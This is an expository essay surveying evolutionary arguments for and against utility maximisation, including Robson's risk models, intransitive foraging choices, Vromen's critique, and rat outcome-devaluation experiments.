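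Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, drew this conclusion and added that the fittest type may even choose a gamble that looks worse in every respect. Suppose individuals can each toss their own coin for 0.9 or 2.9 expected offspring, or all rely on a single toss for 1 or 3. A type whose members toss their own coins multiplies by 1.9 each generation, while one whose members share a toss typically multiplies by √3, or about 1.73. Selection therefore favours the first gamble, although an individual who cared only about its own offspring would always prefer the second.

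The fittest type can also prefer a mixture to either of its ingredients, like the diner who wanted the waiter to toss a coin for her. Suppose each individual takes the shared gamble with a probability of one in five and the steady 1.9 otherwise. When the coin comes up heads, the type averages 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.12 offspring. When it comes up tails, it averages 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.72. It typically multiplies by √(2.12 × 1.72), or about 1.91, which beats both the gamble and the steady option:

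| Type | Typical growth per generation | Typical number per founder after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| All gamble, each with its own coin | × 2 | 1,050,000 |
| One in five gambles, on a shared coin | × 1.91 | 416,000 |
| None gamble | × 1.9 | 376,000 |
| All gamble, on a shared coin | × 1.73 | 59,000 |

A type can get a similar benefit if its members have different tastes. Heller and Nehama (2023) show in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that when risks are shared, the choices that maximise long-run growth come from a population whose members differ in how much they dislike risk.

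Mixing also leads to a strange plan. Suppose each individual rolls a five-sided die, and those who roll a 1 are supposed to gamble. Someone who has rolled a 1 might reason that the other four faces no longer matter, and that a type that always takes the shared gamble does worse than one that never does. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would gamble and the type would lose the benefit of mixing. The fittest individual sticks to the plan because of what it would have done if the die had landed differently.

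Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, reach this conclusion in a model that generalises Robson's. They find that selection requires dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one would have made in advance. To be dynamically consistent, the fittest type must systematically violate consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Economists often treat both dynamic consistency and consequentialism as requirements of rationality.

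### Growth without generations

The difference between shared and individual risk may depend on dividing time into generations. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, studied a population that grows continuously and found that the difference can disappear.

We can see why by making the steps smaller. If a shared coin decides whether a population grows by 1 or 3 per cent each month, it typically multiplies by √(1.01 × 1.03), or 1.01995, each month. This is almost the same as growing by a steady 2 per cent. The gap shrinks as the steps get shorter, and vanishes in continuous time.

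Robatto and Szentes show that when the shared risk affects birth and death rates, the fittest type maximises expected utility and treats shared and individual risk alike. But natural disasters that suddenly reduce the population still make the fittest type less tolerant of shared risk, in a way that expected utility can't represent. In an example from Robson and Robalino, a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that only 3 per cent of the population survive adds about 1 percentage point to an individual's annual risk of death, but takes about 3.5 percentage points off the population's long-run growth rate.

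Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, argue that the discrete and continuous results don't contradict each other, because they compare the same gamble with different alternatives. The gamble on 1 or 3 offspring is also a gamble between continuous growth rates of 0 and ln 3, or about 1.10. A population that grew steadily at the average of those rates would multiply by about 1.73 per generation, and so would a typical population that took the gamble. The gamble leads to slower growth only when the alternative is steady multiplication by 2.

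Robson and Samuelson show that a difference usually returns if fertility depends on age. In Robatto and Szentes's main model, newborns can reproduce immediately. But if fertility begins only at a certain age, and everyone past that age experiences the same random changes in fertility, the population grows more slowly than it would if fertility stayed at its average. The delay before the first birth has much the same effect as dividing time into generations.

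But shared risk is sometimes beneficial in these models. Rare shared changes in mortality at any age speed up growth, as do rare shared changes in fertility at young ages, but the same changes in fertility at old ages slow it down. Robson and Samuelson infer that selection should favour people who seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them later. They suggest this might lead people to gradually leave the stock market as they get older.

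### Boxes and lasers

Since the theory allows different attitudes to shared risk, Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino looked for them in an experiment, which Robson and Robalino describe. Each subject stacks between 0 and 50 boxes, and a laser then fires at a random height. The subject earns a fixed amount per box if the laser misses the stack, and nothing if it hits. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, and a more cautious person would stack fewer.

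When subjects played alone, they stacked 19.5 boxes on average. Each subject also played one of three social versions:

- In LEAD, her choice set the height of 30 other people's stacks too, and everyone faced the same laser.
- In POS, she chose only for herself, but she saw 30 other people's stacks and faced the same laser as they did.
- In NEG, her stack hung from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost.

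Her own chances of winning with any given number of boxes were the same as when she played alone. If she cared only about her own winnings, as the conventional theory assumes, she should have stacked the same number as she did alone.

Subjects stacked significantly fewer boxes in LEAD and POS than they did alone. They stacked slightly more in NEG, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. POS is the important comparison, because in LEAD subjects might just have felt uneasy about taking risks on behalf of others. The result in NEG makes it less likely that seeing other people's stacks was enough to make subjects cautious.

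The effect may be small. Robson and Robalino measure risk attitudes by assuming that the utility of a payment x is xʳ, where a lower r means more caution. They put r at 0.738 when subjects played alone and report that it fell by 0.0118 in LEAD. At that level, the fall would amount to about a fifth of a box. However, they say the fall is comparable to the difference between men and women.

The evolutionary approach suggested the experiment, which counts in its favour, and Robson and Robalino emphasise that their prediction came "from left field". But the experiment tests particular evolutionary models better than it tests the approach as a whole. If subjects had ignored the correlation, that would have fitted Robatto and Szentes's result for birth and death rates, and if they had liked it, that would have fitted models in which shared risk speeds up growth.

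The results also do not show that the caution evolved. Thirty strangers in a laboratory are a tiny part of any population, so sharing their luck makes almost no difference to a type's growth. Robson and Robalino suggest that people apply a rule of thumb suited to larger groups. That is possible, but subjects would behave the same way if they had learned to value money more when those around them have less.

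### Does selection make choices consistent?

Gintis claimed only that evolved organisms are likely to choose consistently over some range of actions. This is natural to expect, because if A leads to more offspring than B, and B to more than C, then A leads to more than C, and an organism that chose C over A would have fewer offspring.

Some animals choose very consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male flies' choices ranked females from ten inbred strains in a single transitive order, and that these choices led to more offspring for the males. With ten strains, random choices would be very unlikely to produce such an order. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that even this tiny worm chooses consistently in a test that accounts for the quantity of food as well as its type.

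Yet selection evidently doesn't remove every inconsistency, since the same species of worm can also have circular preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms given three smells at carefully chosen doses preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. This happens because of how single sensory neurons respond to the smells. These preferences needn't help the worms, which may rarely meet that combination outside a laboratory.

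A more serious problem for Gintis's claim is that choosing in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) can maximise fitness. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed this for an animal whose expectations about the future depend on the options around it, including those it doesn't choose. An option it passes up now may protect it later from a run of bad luck.

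A simple case shows how an unchosen option can matter. Suppose a forager comes across two of the following foods, can eat each of them once, and will find nothing else that day:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Time before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 5 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| C | 12 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Given A and B, the animal should eat A first, because A would disappear while it ate B, whereas B will still be there afterwards. Given B and C, it should eat B first for the same reason. Given A and C, it can have only one, so it should take C, which has more energy. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and any other set of choices would get it less food.

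McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found a similar result in 2014 for an animal that maximises its long-run rate of energy gain. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that their model assumes only that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one of them takes a different amount of time to handle. It compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because renovations take different amounts of time, a third house can change which of the other two is the better purchase.

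Some of these violations vanish once we include the forager's state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that experimenters can tell people what the options are, but animals have to learn by experience, and the experience can change their state. An animal that learned about a food alongside a rich alternative may be better fed than one that learned about it alongside a poor one. If the two then choose differently, they may still have the same tastes. In the notation above, f depends on hunger as well as on food.

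Hunger can also affect how consistent an animal's choices are. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey that, after eating her fill, sometimes chose one food over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. A full monkey probably has little to gain from choosing well, so selection would do little to correct such mistakes.

But the forager's state doesn't explain the choices between A, B and C, since it could be equally hungry each time. The 2014 result doesn't rely on changes in the animal's state either. To remove the circle, we have to describe the options as whole courses of action. "B then C" gives 17 units of energy, "A then B" gives 15, C alone 12, A alone 10 and B alone 5. The forager always picks the available course of action with the most energy, so one function fits all its choices.

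This redescription is legitimate, because the forager can see the other food and we can measure how long each one lasts. It also saves a version of Gintis's claim. Selection favours ranking actions consistently by their total effect on fitness, but that needn't produce a consistent ranking of the foods themselves. Someone who recorded only which food the animal ate first would find no utility function over A, B and C.

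The recent study *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence". That seems right about coherence between the items on offer, but too strong as a general statement, because a forager that started with B when it could have had both A and B would get less food.

Predicting what selection favours is harder when the results of a choice depend on what other individuals choose. Alger and Weibull (2019) review models of this kind in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and find that selection favours material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If individuals with a rare new preference often meet each other, selection instead favours a partly moral preference, which Alger and Weibull call Kantian. If everyone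 can see everyone else's preferences, self-interest is unstable in almost all games. So selection can restrict what people maximise, but the restriction depends on these conditions.

### The growth calculation ignores the mechanism

Each evolutionary model excludes some behaviour, sometimes behaviour that conventional economics would require. Hodgson's complaint that some utility function can fit any behaviour therefore doesn't apply to these models.

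These results don't take us from step 2 of the evolutionary argument to step 3, however. Members of the type that averages 1.9 offspring by refusing the shared gamble might assign a value to each option and compare them, have a fixed aversion to anything that looks like the gamble, or copy their parents. If all three mechanisms lead to the same choices and don't otherwise differ in their effect on reproduction, each founder has about 376,000 descendants after 20 generations whichever mechanism its type uses, because the calculation depends only on the number of offspring.

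Robson and Samuelson describe "two equivalent ways" in which selection could produce the right choices. It could give organisms utility functions to maximise, or it could hard-wire the choices. If the choices are hard-wired, the utility function is just the one an economist would use to describe what the organisms do.

Biologists often defend their own models on similar grounds. Critics object that animals can't do the calculations needed to find the best option. *Irrational choice and the value of information* replies that this is a valid point about the processes that control behaviour, but not about models that predict what those processes will achieve. This defence also means that a successful prediction doesn't show whether the animal calculated anything. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a related point about people in *From fitness to utility*, which argues that models of humans as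 fitness maximisers and as utility maximisers have very similar mathematics, but differ in what people maximise and in the mechanisms that fit actions to goals.

Mechanisms that produce the same choices may use different amounts of energy. If comparing values took enough energy to reduce an organism's offspring even slightly, a type that made the same choices with a rule that used less energy would eventually outnumber it. So if selection favours organisms with an internal utility function, the function must either use less energy than the alternatives or lead to better choices in some situations.

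## Why selection might build a utility function into an organism

A utility function could improve an organism's choices by letting it combine two kinds of information. One kind builds up over many generations. If ancestors who liked fatty food left more descendants than those who didn't, their descendants will like it too, without knowing anything about nutrition. The other kind is local. A forager can see that the berries by the river are ripe this week, but selection works far too slowly to supply that information.

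Economists call similar situations principal-agent problems. The owner of a firm (the principal) knows what she wants from it, but the manager (the agent) knows much more about how it runs from day to day. The owner therefore does better by leaving many decisions to the manager and writing a contract that gives him a reason to make them well. Robson and Robalino, who credit the analogy to the economist Ken Binmore, compare natural selection to the owner, the individual to the manager, and the utility function to the contract.

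Selection has no knowledge or goals, so the principal-agent analogy stands for the claim that organisms built with a utility function would leave more descendants than organisms built differently. The analogy is imperfect because, as Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, selection can shape the agent's preferences, which no employer can do.

### Old foods in new places

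Robson and Robalino make the argument precise with a model of foraging. An animal divides its time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. The rate at which it produces offspring is a function f of the amounts it gathers, like the function in the last section but with several foods instead of one.

If each place yielded the same amount of each food for long enough, selection could lead the animal to inherit the best place to look for each food and the best division of its time, leaving it nothing to decide. But suppose the yields change too quickly for selection to keep up, though the animal can observe them, and the effect of each food on reproduction stays the same. Robson and Robalino say that one way to get the best result is then for the animal to inherit f as its utility function, along with the motivation to maximise it.

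For example, suppose there are two foods, meat and roots, and f is the square root of the amount of meat plus the square root of the amount of roots. In a good hunting year, a full day's hunting brings in 0.8 units of meat and a full day's digging brings in 0.2 units of roots. In a bad year these numbers are reversed. An animal that maximises f hunts for 80 per cent of its time in good years and 20 per cent in bad years, and f always comes to √0.64 + √0.04 = 1. An animal with a fixed plan can't match this:

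| How the animal divides its time | f in a good hunting year | f in a bad hunting year |
|---|---|---|
| Always 80 per cent hunting | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always half and half | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Whatever maximises f that year | 1 | 1 |

The best fixed plan is to divide the time equally, and it produces about 5 per cent fewer offspring than maximising f. If the two types started in equal numbers, the type that maximises f would outnumber the type with the fixed plan by about 14 to 1 after 50 generations. But if the brain tissue needed for maximising f reduced an animal's offspring by more than about 5 per cent, selection would favour the fixed plan. The foraging model doesn't include this reduction.

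An animal could also get 1 in both kinds of year by inheriting two instructions, one to hunt for 80 per cent of its time when game is plentiful and the other to hunt for 20 per cent when it is scarce. These instructions don't put a value on anything. But the number of instructions grows quickly as foods are added. With ten foods, each of which could be plentiful or scarce, the animal would need 1,024, and still more if scarcity came in degrees. One utility function over the ten foods covers all of these cases, including combinations that none of the animal's ancestors ever met.

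Robson made a similar argument in 2001. Suppose an animal has to choose between foods that it meets in pairs. If it inherits a separate instruction for every pair, N foods require N(N − 1)/2 instructions. If it inherits a value for each food, it needs only N values and the ability to compare them. Suppose that each instruction or value uses 1 unit of energy and the ability to compare uses 100. Inheriting values then takes less energy once there are 16 foods. With 100 foods, the values and the ability to compare them use 200 units, while the instructions use 4,950.

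### Why care about food?

Since selection depends on offspring, it may seem odd that animals want food for its own sake. They could want only offspring and treat food as a means of getting them.

Robson and Robalino answer that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. In a stable population with sexual reproduction, a couple has only two on average. In their example, option A leads to 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise to 1, while option B leads to 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise to 1. An individual that cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and picks at random if they tie.

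A does better in the trial with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and there is a 4/9 chance of a tie. The individual therefore commits to A with a probability of 4/9 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/3, and makes the wrong choice a third of the time. More trials would reduce this error slowly. After five trials of each option, the individual would still choose B about 14 per cent of the time, and by then it would have had 15 offspring on average.

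An individual with an inherited preference for A never makes this mistake, because its preference reflects the results of many ancestors' choices. It has 5/3 (about 1.67) offspring on average, while the individual that tries each option once averages about 1.56 afterwards. After 20 generations, this difference makes the type with the inherited preference about four times as numerous as the other.

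This explains why an animal should inherit information about food instead of learning it from how many offspring it has. But it doesn't explain why the animal should inherit a utility function, because an animal that follows the rule "always take A" never makes a mistake either. A utility function becomes useful when the animal also knows something its ancestors didn't, such as that A is far away today and may be gone by the time the animal arrives.

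Robson compares an organism's use of food as a guide with the way the chess computer Deep Blue scores positions. A program can't usually look far enough ahead to see who will win, so it scores each position by which pieces are left and where they are. One could set the scores by studying many complete games to find how much each piece adds to the chance of winning. Food is valuable to an organism in the same way, because it adds to the chance of reproducing.

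### Two results about learning

In the last example, the individual inherited a preference for A itself. Robson's 2001 paper considers a harder problem with unfamiliar gambles, which economists call a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. An individual repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. The payoff from each is food, which determines how fast the individual produces offspring. Robson proved two results about this problem that support very different conclusions.

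An individual can do as well as possible with a simple rule and the right utility function when there are very many repetitions. As Vromen describes it, the individual alternates between the gambles and keeps a running total of the difference between their utilities. When the total passes a critical value in either direction, the individual commits to the gamble that is ahead.

We can apply the rule to the square-root example from the last section. One gamble gives 1 or 9 units of food with equal probability, which have utilities of 1 and 3, and the other always gives 4.5 units, with a utility of about 2.12. In each round, the risky gamble either gains 0.88 on the safe one or loses 1.12, so it falls behind by 0.12 on average. If the animal commits when the total reaches 10, it will wrongly choose the risky gamble about 7 per cent of the time. If it waits until the total reaches 20, it will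 be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time but will need about 170 rounds on average. That delay matters little if the animal has many thousands of choices ahead of it. If it added up food instead of utility, it would usually commit to the risky gamble, which brings in more food but fewer offspring.

The animal can follow this rule without any beliefs about probabilities, such as the chance of getting 9 units, because gambles that succeed more often add more to the total.

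The other result, mentioned earlier, is that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the gambles are has f implicit in it, in what Robson calls "a revealed preference sense". Such a rule must almost always settle on the gamble with the higher average f, so we could work out f by watching which gambles the animal settles on.

This gives us only representational utility. An animal could remember how often each gamble had produced each amount of food, then look up its pair of records in an enormous inherited table that listed which gamble to choose for every possible pair. Its choices would reveal f exactly, even though it never assigned a value to 4 units of food.

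One of the two results shows that a mechanism that adds up utilities is sufficient for success, and the other shows that a certain pattern of choices is necessary. Neither shows that the mechanism itself is necessary, so an animal with a different mechanism might do just as well.

### Why evolved utility differs from fitness

If an animal could work out exactly how its actions affected its chances of reproducing, a taste for food would give it no further advantage. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove this in a model where an individual either accepts or rejects an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. Either choice may lead to success or failure, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The individual has a rough estimate of its chance of success under each choice, and success has a utility of 1. Samuelson and Swinkels then ask whether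 it would also help for eating to have its own utility, y, regardless of the outcome.

The answer depends on the mistakes the individual makes when it finds the choice difficult. Suppose that when it estimates that eating improves its chance of success by t, eating really improves it by 0.1 + 0.5t on average. If it thinks eating makes no difference, it should eat, because eating adds 0.1 on average. It should eat unless it thinks eating reduces its chance of success by more than 0.2. It will do this if eating has a utility of 0.2.

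Suppose an individual usually thinks eating will improve its chances by 0.6, when the true improvement is 0.4. It still does better if it likes eating for its own sake. The usual overestimate doesn't matter, because the individual would eat in those cases anyway. The added utility changes its choice only when the decision is close, and in close decisions it underestimates the value of eating.

If the individual's estimates were worse, it would need a higher utility for eating. If eating really improved its chances by 0.1 + 0.1t, the best utility for eating would be 1, the same as for success. The individual would then eat unless it was certain that eating meant failure and not eating meant success. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't decide to stop blinking for more than a few seconds, since we are unlikely to have good evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

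Selection can adjust an animal's tastes more easily than it can correct its mistaken beliefs. Mutations can make an animal like carrots a little more or a little less, and those with the best taste for carrots then have the most offspring. It is much harder for mutations to produce an animal that knows what vitamin A is and how it affects health. Samuelson and Swinkels model this difficulty by assuming that individuals must interpret all their evidence with the same rule. They show that even the best such rule generally leaves mistakes that a utility on eating can correct.

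This also leads them to predict that the utility of a choice will often depend on what else is available. A person may judge the dangers of a planned hunt well, but judge the risk of a coming famine badly when looking at a steak. Suppose it is best to hunt unless hunting seems to reduce one's chances by more than 0.1, and to eat an available steak unless eating it seems to reduce them by more than 0.3. A single utility for eating can't produce both thresholds, but a utility of 0.1 for eating and −0.2 for leaving a visible steak uneaten can.

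A diner who can smell steak may enjoy her salad less than she would at home, and may wish she had gone somewhere else. Her utility function would have to treat "salad with steak nearby" as a different option from "salad". She can detect the steak, and we can test whether its smell changes what she chooses, so this redescription doesn't make utility theory empty as the earlier ones did.

Rayo and Robson calculate how far utility should depart from offspring when ancestral experience and the individual's own information disagree. In one of their examples, a hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many of them. They suggest that ancestral experience is a more precise guide to large animals with fangs than anything she can find out herself, whereas she often has good reasons to cross a river.

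Here is how their formula would work with some made-up numbers. Suppose fitness falls with the square of the difference between the distance the hiker keeps from a bear and the best distance. Ancestral experience points to 100 metres, and she estimates 60. If ancestral experience is three times as precise as her own information, the best distance is three-quarters of the way from her estimate to the ancestral one, or 90 metres. She doesn't need to know anything about her ancestors to choose it. It is enough if her utility is

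offspring − 3 × (distance − 100)²,

because 90 metres is the distance that maximises the average of this, given what she believes. For a danger where her own information is three times as precise as her ancestors', the 3 becomes 1/3, and she keeps a distance of 70 metres. Fear does the work that knowledge of her ancestors' experience would otherwise do.

Rayo and Robson also acknowledge the limits of this argument. They describe a different utility function that leads to the best choice every time. It gives 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to all others, much like the recipe that gave 1 to steak on Monday and fish on Tuesday. They say it would turn the individual into "an automaton" and reject it as unrealistic. Their "speculative" argument is that an intelligent animal would be more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions. They add that humans may have the mechanism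 in their model through "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry.

That concession is quite important, because both this model and that of Samuelson and Swinkels start with individuals who maximise expected utility, then derive the utility function that would serve them best. We can learn from this what a maximiser should want, and why she shouldn't want only offspring, but not whether maximisers would have outcompeted animals that chose in some other way.

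### Vromen's objections

Vromen attacked Robson's argument on this point and several others in 2003. He first defended it against the charge that it is circular because it uses economic theory to prove that economic theory is correct. Robson uses the theory to predict which types will have the most offspring, and some other kind of decision-maker could have turned out to do better than one who maximises utility.

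Vromen objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit. He also questions the appeal to novelty, because selection can give an animal the right utility for a new food only if the food stays around for many generations, and by then it is no longer new.

This is a good objection to Robson's 2002 argument, in which new combinations of goods keep appearing. It is less damaging to the 2025 foraging model, where the foods are old and only their locations and yields are new. Foraging animals certainly face that problem. Robson also cites a 1978 experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible payoff. So at least one species handles such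 problems well, though the experiment doesn't show what mechanism the birds use or that selection for solving bandit problems produced it.

Robson says that preferences evolved before rationality, but Vromen also objects that Robson's individuals can already keep an accurate running total over a long series of trials, which could be hard even for humans. Vromen suggests a more plausible rule for a simple animal, which is to stay with a gamble if the last result was satisfying enough and otherwise to switch.

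This rule sometimes works very well. In the example where the animal chooses between a gamble on 1 or 9 units and a certain 4.5, an animal satisfied by any utility above 2 will leave the gamble the first time it gets 1 unit and stay with the safe option for ever. But an animal that needs a utility of 2.5 will leave the safe option every time it tries it, and spend two-thirds of its time on the gamble, which is the worse option. Both animals have the right utility function, in that food satisfies them in proportion to its effect on their offspring. Neither maximises it, because they never compare the two options.

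Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the evolution of intelligence, not of utility. To explain utility, he says, Robson should have given the same mental abilities to animals with and without a utility function. The demand is fair, but utility and mental ability may be impossible to separate completely. Values are not much use to an animal that can't compare them, and the ability to compare them is no use without them. The two might have evolved together, a little at a time.

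Vromen also thinks Robson compares flexible maximisers with a weak rival, creatures whose genes dictate every choice. Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such creatures. Vromen's alternative is a collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which responds to particular conditions, like the two instructions about hunting. Such a collection can be flexible without any general ability to compare options.

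Vromen's last main objection is to Robson's calculation, which favours utility functions partly because it assumes that a rigid creature needs a separate instruction for every pair of foods. Vromen sees no reason why it should. An animal could inherit a ranked list of 100 foods and eat whichever available one ranks highest. The list needs 100 entries, just as a utility function would need 100 values, and the animal doesn't have to be able to compare values. The list fails only when quantities or probabilities matter, for example when the animal must choose between a good chance of meat and a certainty of roots. So the best reason for having a utility function is probably the need to weigh how much of each food the animal can get and how likely it is to get it, rather than the number of foods.

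Robson's calculation also assumes that the ability to compare values uses resources only once. Vromen replies that every comparison uses energy, and that a full account would include the resources needed to encode the values and abilities in the genes, grow the brain, and run it. With all of these included, it is "not at all obvious" that the animal with utilities wins. It isn't obvious that it loses either, and settling the matter would require estimates that neither Robson nor Vromen provides.

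### Thirst, hunger and a common scale

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives a more modest defence of the idea that selection favoured inner values. By a preference he means an internal state that represents the expected value of an action or situation, and he is thinking more of rats and insects than of people. These states needn't be conscious. They are similar to substantive utility, but Spurrett doesn't require them to be complete or perfectly consistent.

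He argues that preferences help animals choose actions efficiently. The benefits and drawbacks of an action take very different forms, such as water, calories, time and the risk of meeting a predator, and they change with the animal's condition. A waterhole with a lion nearby might be worth visiting for an animal close to dying of thirst, but not for one that drank an hour ago. If the animal gives each action a value that reflects all this, it can pick the action with the highest value.

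An animal could avoid this by always putting one need above another. Spurrett's example is the sea slug, which eats almost anything but doesn't eat the eggs it is laying. A hormone released during laying suppresses eating, so the slug doesn't need to represent its eggs as bad food. Kim Sterelny has argued that most animals could manage with a fairly fixed order of drives, because an animal's signals about its own needs, unlike signals from predators or rivals, aren't under selection to mislead it.

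Spurrett replies that the body's signals can be hard to interpret even when nothing is trying to deceive it. Artificial sweeteners set off the same receptors as sugar, and an animal that needs to know whether it is cold has to combine signals from receptors spread unevenly over its skin. He also says that an animal with a fixed order of drives will miss benefits it could have had. Suppose thirst always comes before hunger, and an animal can go to a place with 10 units of water and no food or to one with 9 units of water and a large meal. It will go to the first and miss the meal for one extra unit of water.

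This is a good argument that selection would often favour some way of trading off one need against another, but it doesn't prove that the animal must have a common scale. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, wrote that the utility of competing rewards "must be represented on a single, common dimension". Spurrett claims only that a common scale is possible and would be useful.

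Spurrett also accepts that the scale may cover only part of an animal's life. A gull could compare eggs by size and colour when deciding which to sit on, and compare fishing grounds by how much food they offer, without comparing an egg with a fish. Something would still have to determine when it stops fishing and goes back to the nest. Spurrett thinks preferences could do this too, but a simpler switch might do it almost as well. His argument about efficiency seems to imply that animals should represent the values of all their options completely and consistently, but he says "none of them do". Selection may therefore have built several partial scales, whereas the economist's utility function is supposed to cover everything.

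### From useful behaviour to motives

Koliofotis (2020), in *Applying evolutionary methods in economics*, raises the more general problem that many different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. This is his objection to the second step of a method that the economist Terence Burnham proposed for discovering human preferences. In that method, a researcher first works out which behaviour would have been best in the environment where it evolved, then infers the preferences behind that behaviour, and finally tests in an experiment how those preferences operate today.

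His example is the strategy "tit for tat", in which a person cooperates at first and then copies the other person's last move. It can do very well when the same people meet repeatedly, and that may be part of why humans cooperate. But someone could play tit for tat because she wants the benefits of future cooperation, cares about the other person, or wants a fair outcome.

Koliofotis recommends that economists build models in which preferences themselves evolve, like those Alger describes. Such a model can rule out some motives. A person who cares about fairness may behave differently from a selfish one when the other player can't retaliate, and this may affect how many descendants each leaves.

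A model in which different preferences compete can't show whether selection favours maximising if every animal in it already maximises something. It also needs animals that don't maximise, such as the forager with a list of instructions, the one that stays whenever it is satisfied, and the one with a fixed order of drives. All the animals would have to face the same changing environment and have fewer offspring the more resources their brains use. In the example with meat and roots, an animal that maximised f could lose up to about 5 per cent of its offspring to the machinery for maximising and still do as well as a rival that divided its time equally. If the rival instead had the two instructions about hunting, the maximiser could lose no more offspring to its machinery than the rival lost by using the instructions.

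## Different mechanisms that produce the same choices

Two hypothetical foragers live on berries, nuts and roots. One stores a value for a handful of each food (8 for berries, 5 for nuts and 3 for roots) and goes to whichever available food has the highest value. The other has no values, only a list of responses: go to berries if there are any, otherwise to nuts, and to roots if there are neither. In their usual wood they always make the same choice, so one utility function fits both.

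Now suppose each forager visits another valley where only berries grow, eats a great many and is violently sick. In the forager with values, the sickness lowers the value of berries from 8 to −2. The next morning both foragers come to a familiar clearing with berries on one side and nuts on the other. The forager with values compares −2 with 5 and goes to the nuts. The forager with the list still has berries at the top, so it goes to the berries.

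We have to watch where the two foragers go before either of them eats. If the forager with the list gets sick again in the clearing, it may learn to avoid berries there, and the two will make the same choices again.

A forager without a utility function could also go to the nuts if it had a ranked list of foods and a rule that moves any food to the bottom when sickness follows it. We could tell this forager from the one with values by making the berries only slightly unpleasant, so that their value falls from 8 to 5.5. The forager with values should still prefer one handful of berries to one of nuts, but it should now prefer two handfuls of roots to one of berries if the values of handfuls add up. A ranking of foods doesn't contain the information needed to make that second choice.

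### Rats that work for food they won't eat

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. They then let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about what pressing led to. The rats pressed less if their aversion was to the food they had worked for.

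Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing must have come from which food the lever used to produce. A rat that had learned only to press whenever it saw the lever would have had no reason to slow down.

These rats hadn't had much practice. Each had earned 100 rewards, 50 of them for a single press and 50 for about nine presses on average (Nelson, 2006, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*). The year after that experiment, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500. With 100 rewards, an aversion to the food again reduced pressing. With 500, the rats with the aversion pressed about as much as those without it. Yet they too pressed less when the lever started to deliver food again, so they had acquired the aversion.

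A rat like this is awkward for revealed preference, because its pressing suggests that it wants the pellets, but it avoids them when it gets them. We could still fit a utility function to its behaviour by saying that it enjoys pressing. But the simple explanation for why it started, that it wanted the pellets, no longer explains why it continues.

Long training seems to have this effect through experience of the food as well as practice at pressing. Nelson describes another of Adams's experiments, in which one group of rats earned 100 rewards and a second earned 500. A third group pressed no more than the first, but received enough free food, with the lever out of reach, to bring their total to 500. An aversion to the food reduced pressing only in the first group.

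Whether a rat keeps responding to devaluation also depends on how the lever delivers food. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much food. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that rats trained on ratio schedules still responded to devaluation when rats trained on interval schedules no longer did. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained to perform several actions for more than one reward also kept responding to devaluation despite long practice.

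*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment with rats that behaved much like the forager with the list. The rats had learned that one signal meant one lever would deliver food pellets and a different signal meant the other lever would. After they developed an aversion to the pellets, they still pressed the correct lever for each signal as often as rats with no aversion did. An observer who saw only these choices might easily have concluded that the rats were weighing what each lever would bring them.

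Both mechanisms seem to exist in the same animal. Nelson describes experiments in which rats trained long enough to form a habit became sensitive to devaluation again when researchers switched off the infralimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Rats with the habit evidently still know what the lever produces, but something stops this knowledge from affecting what they do.

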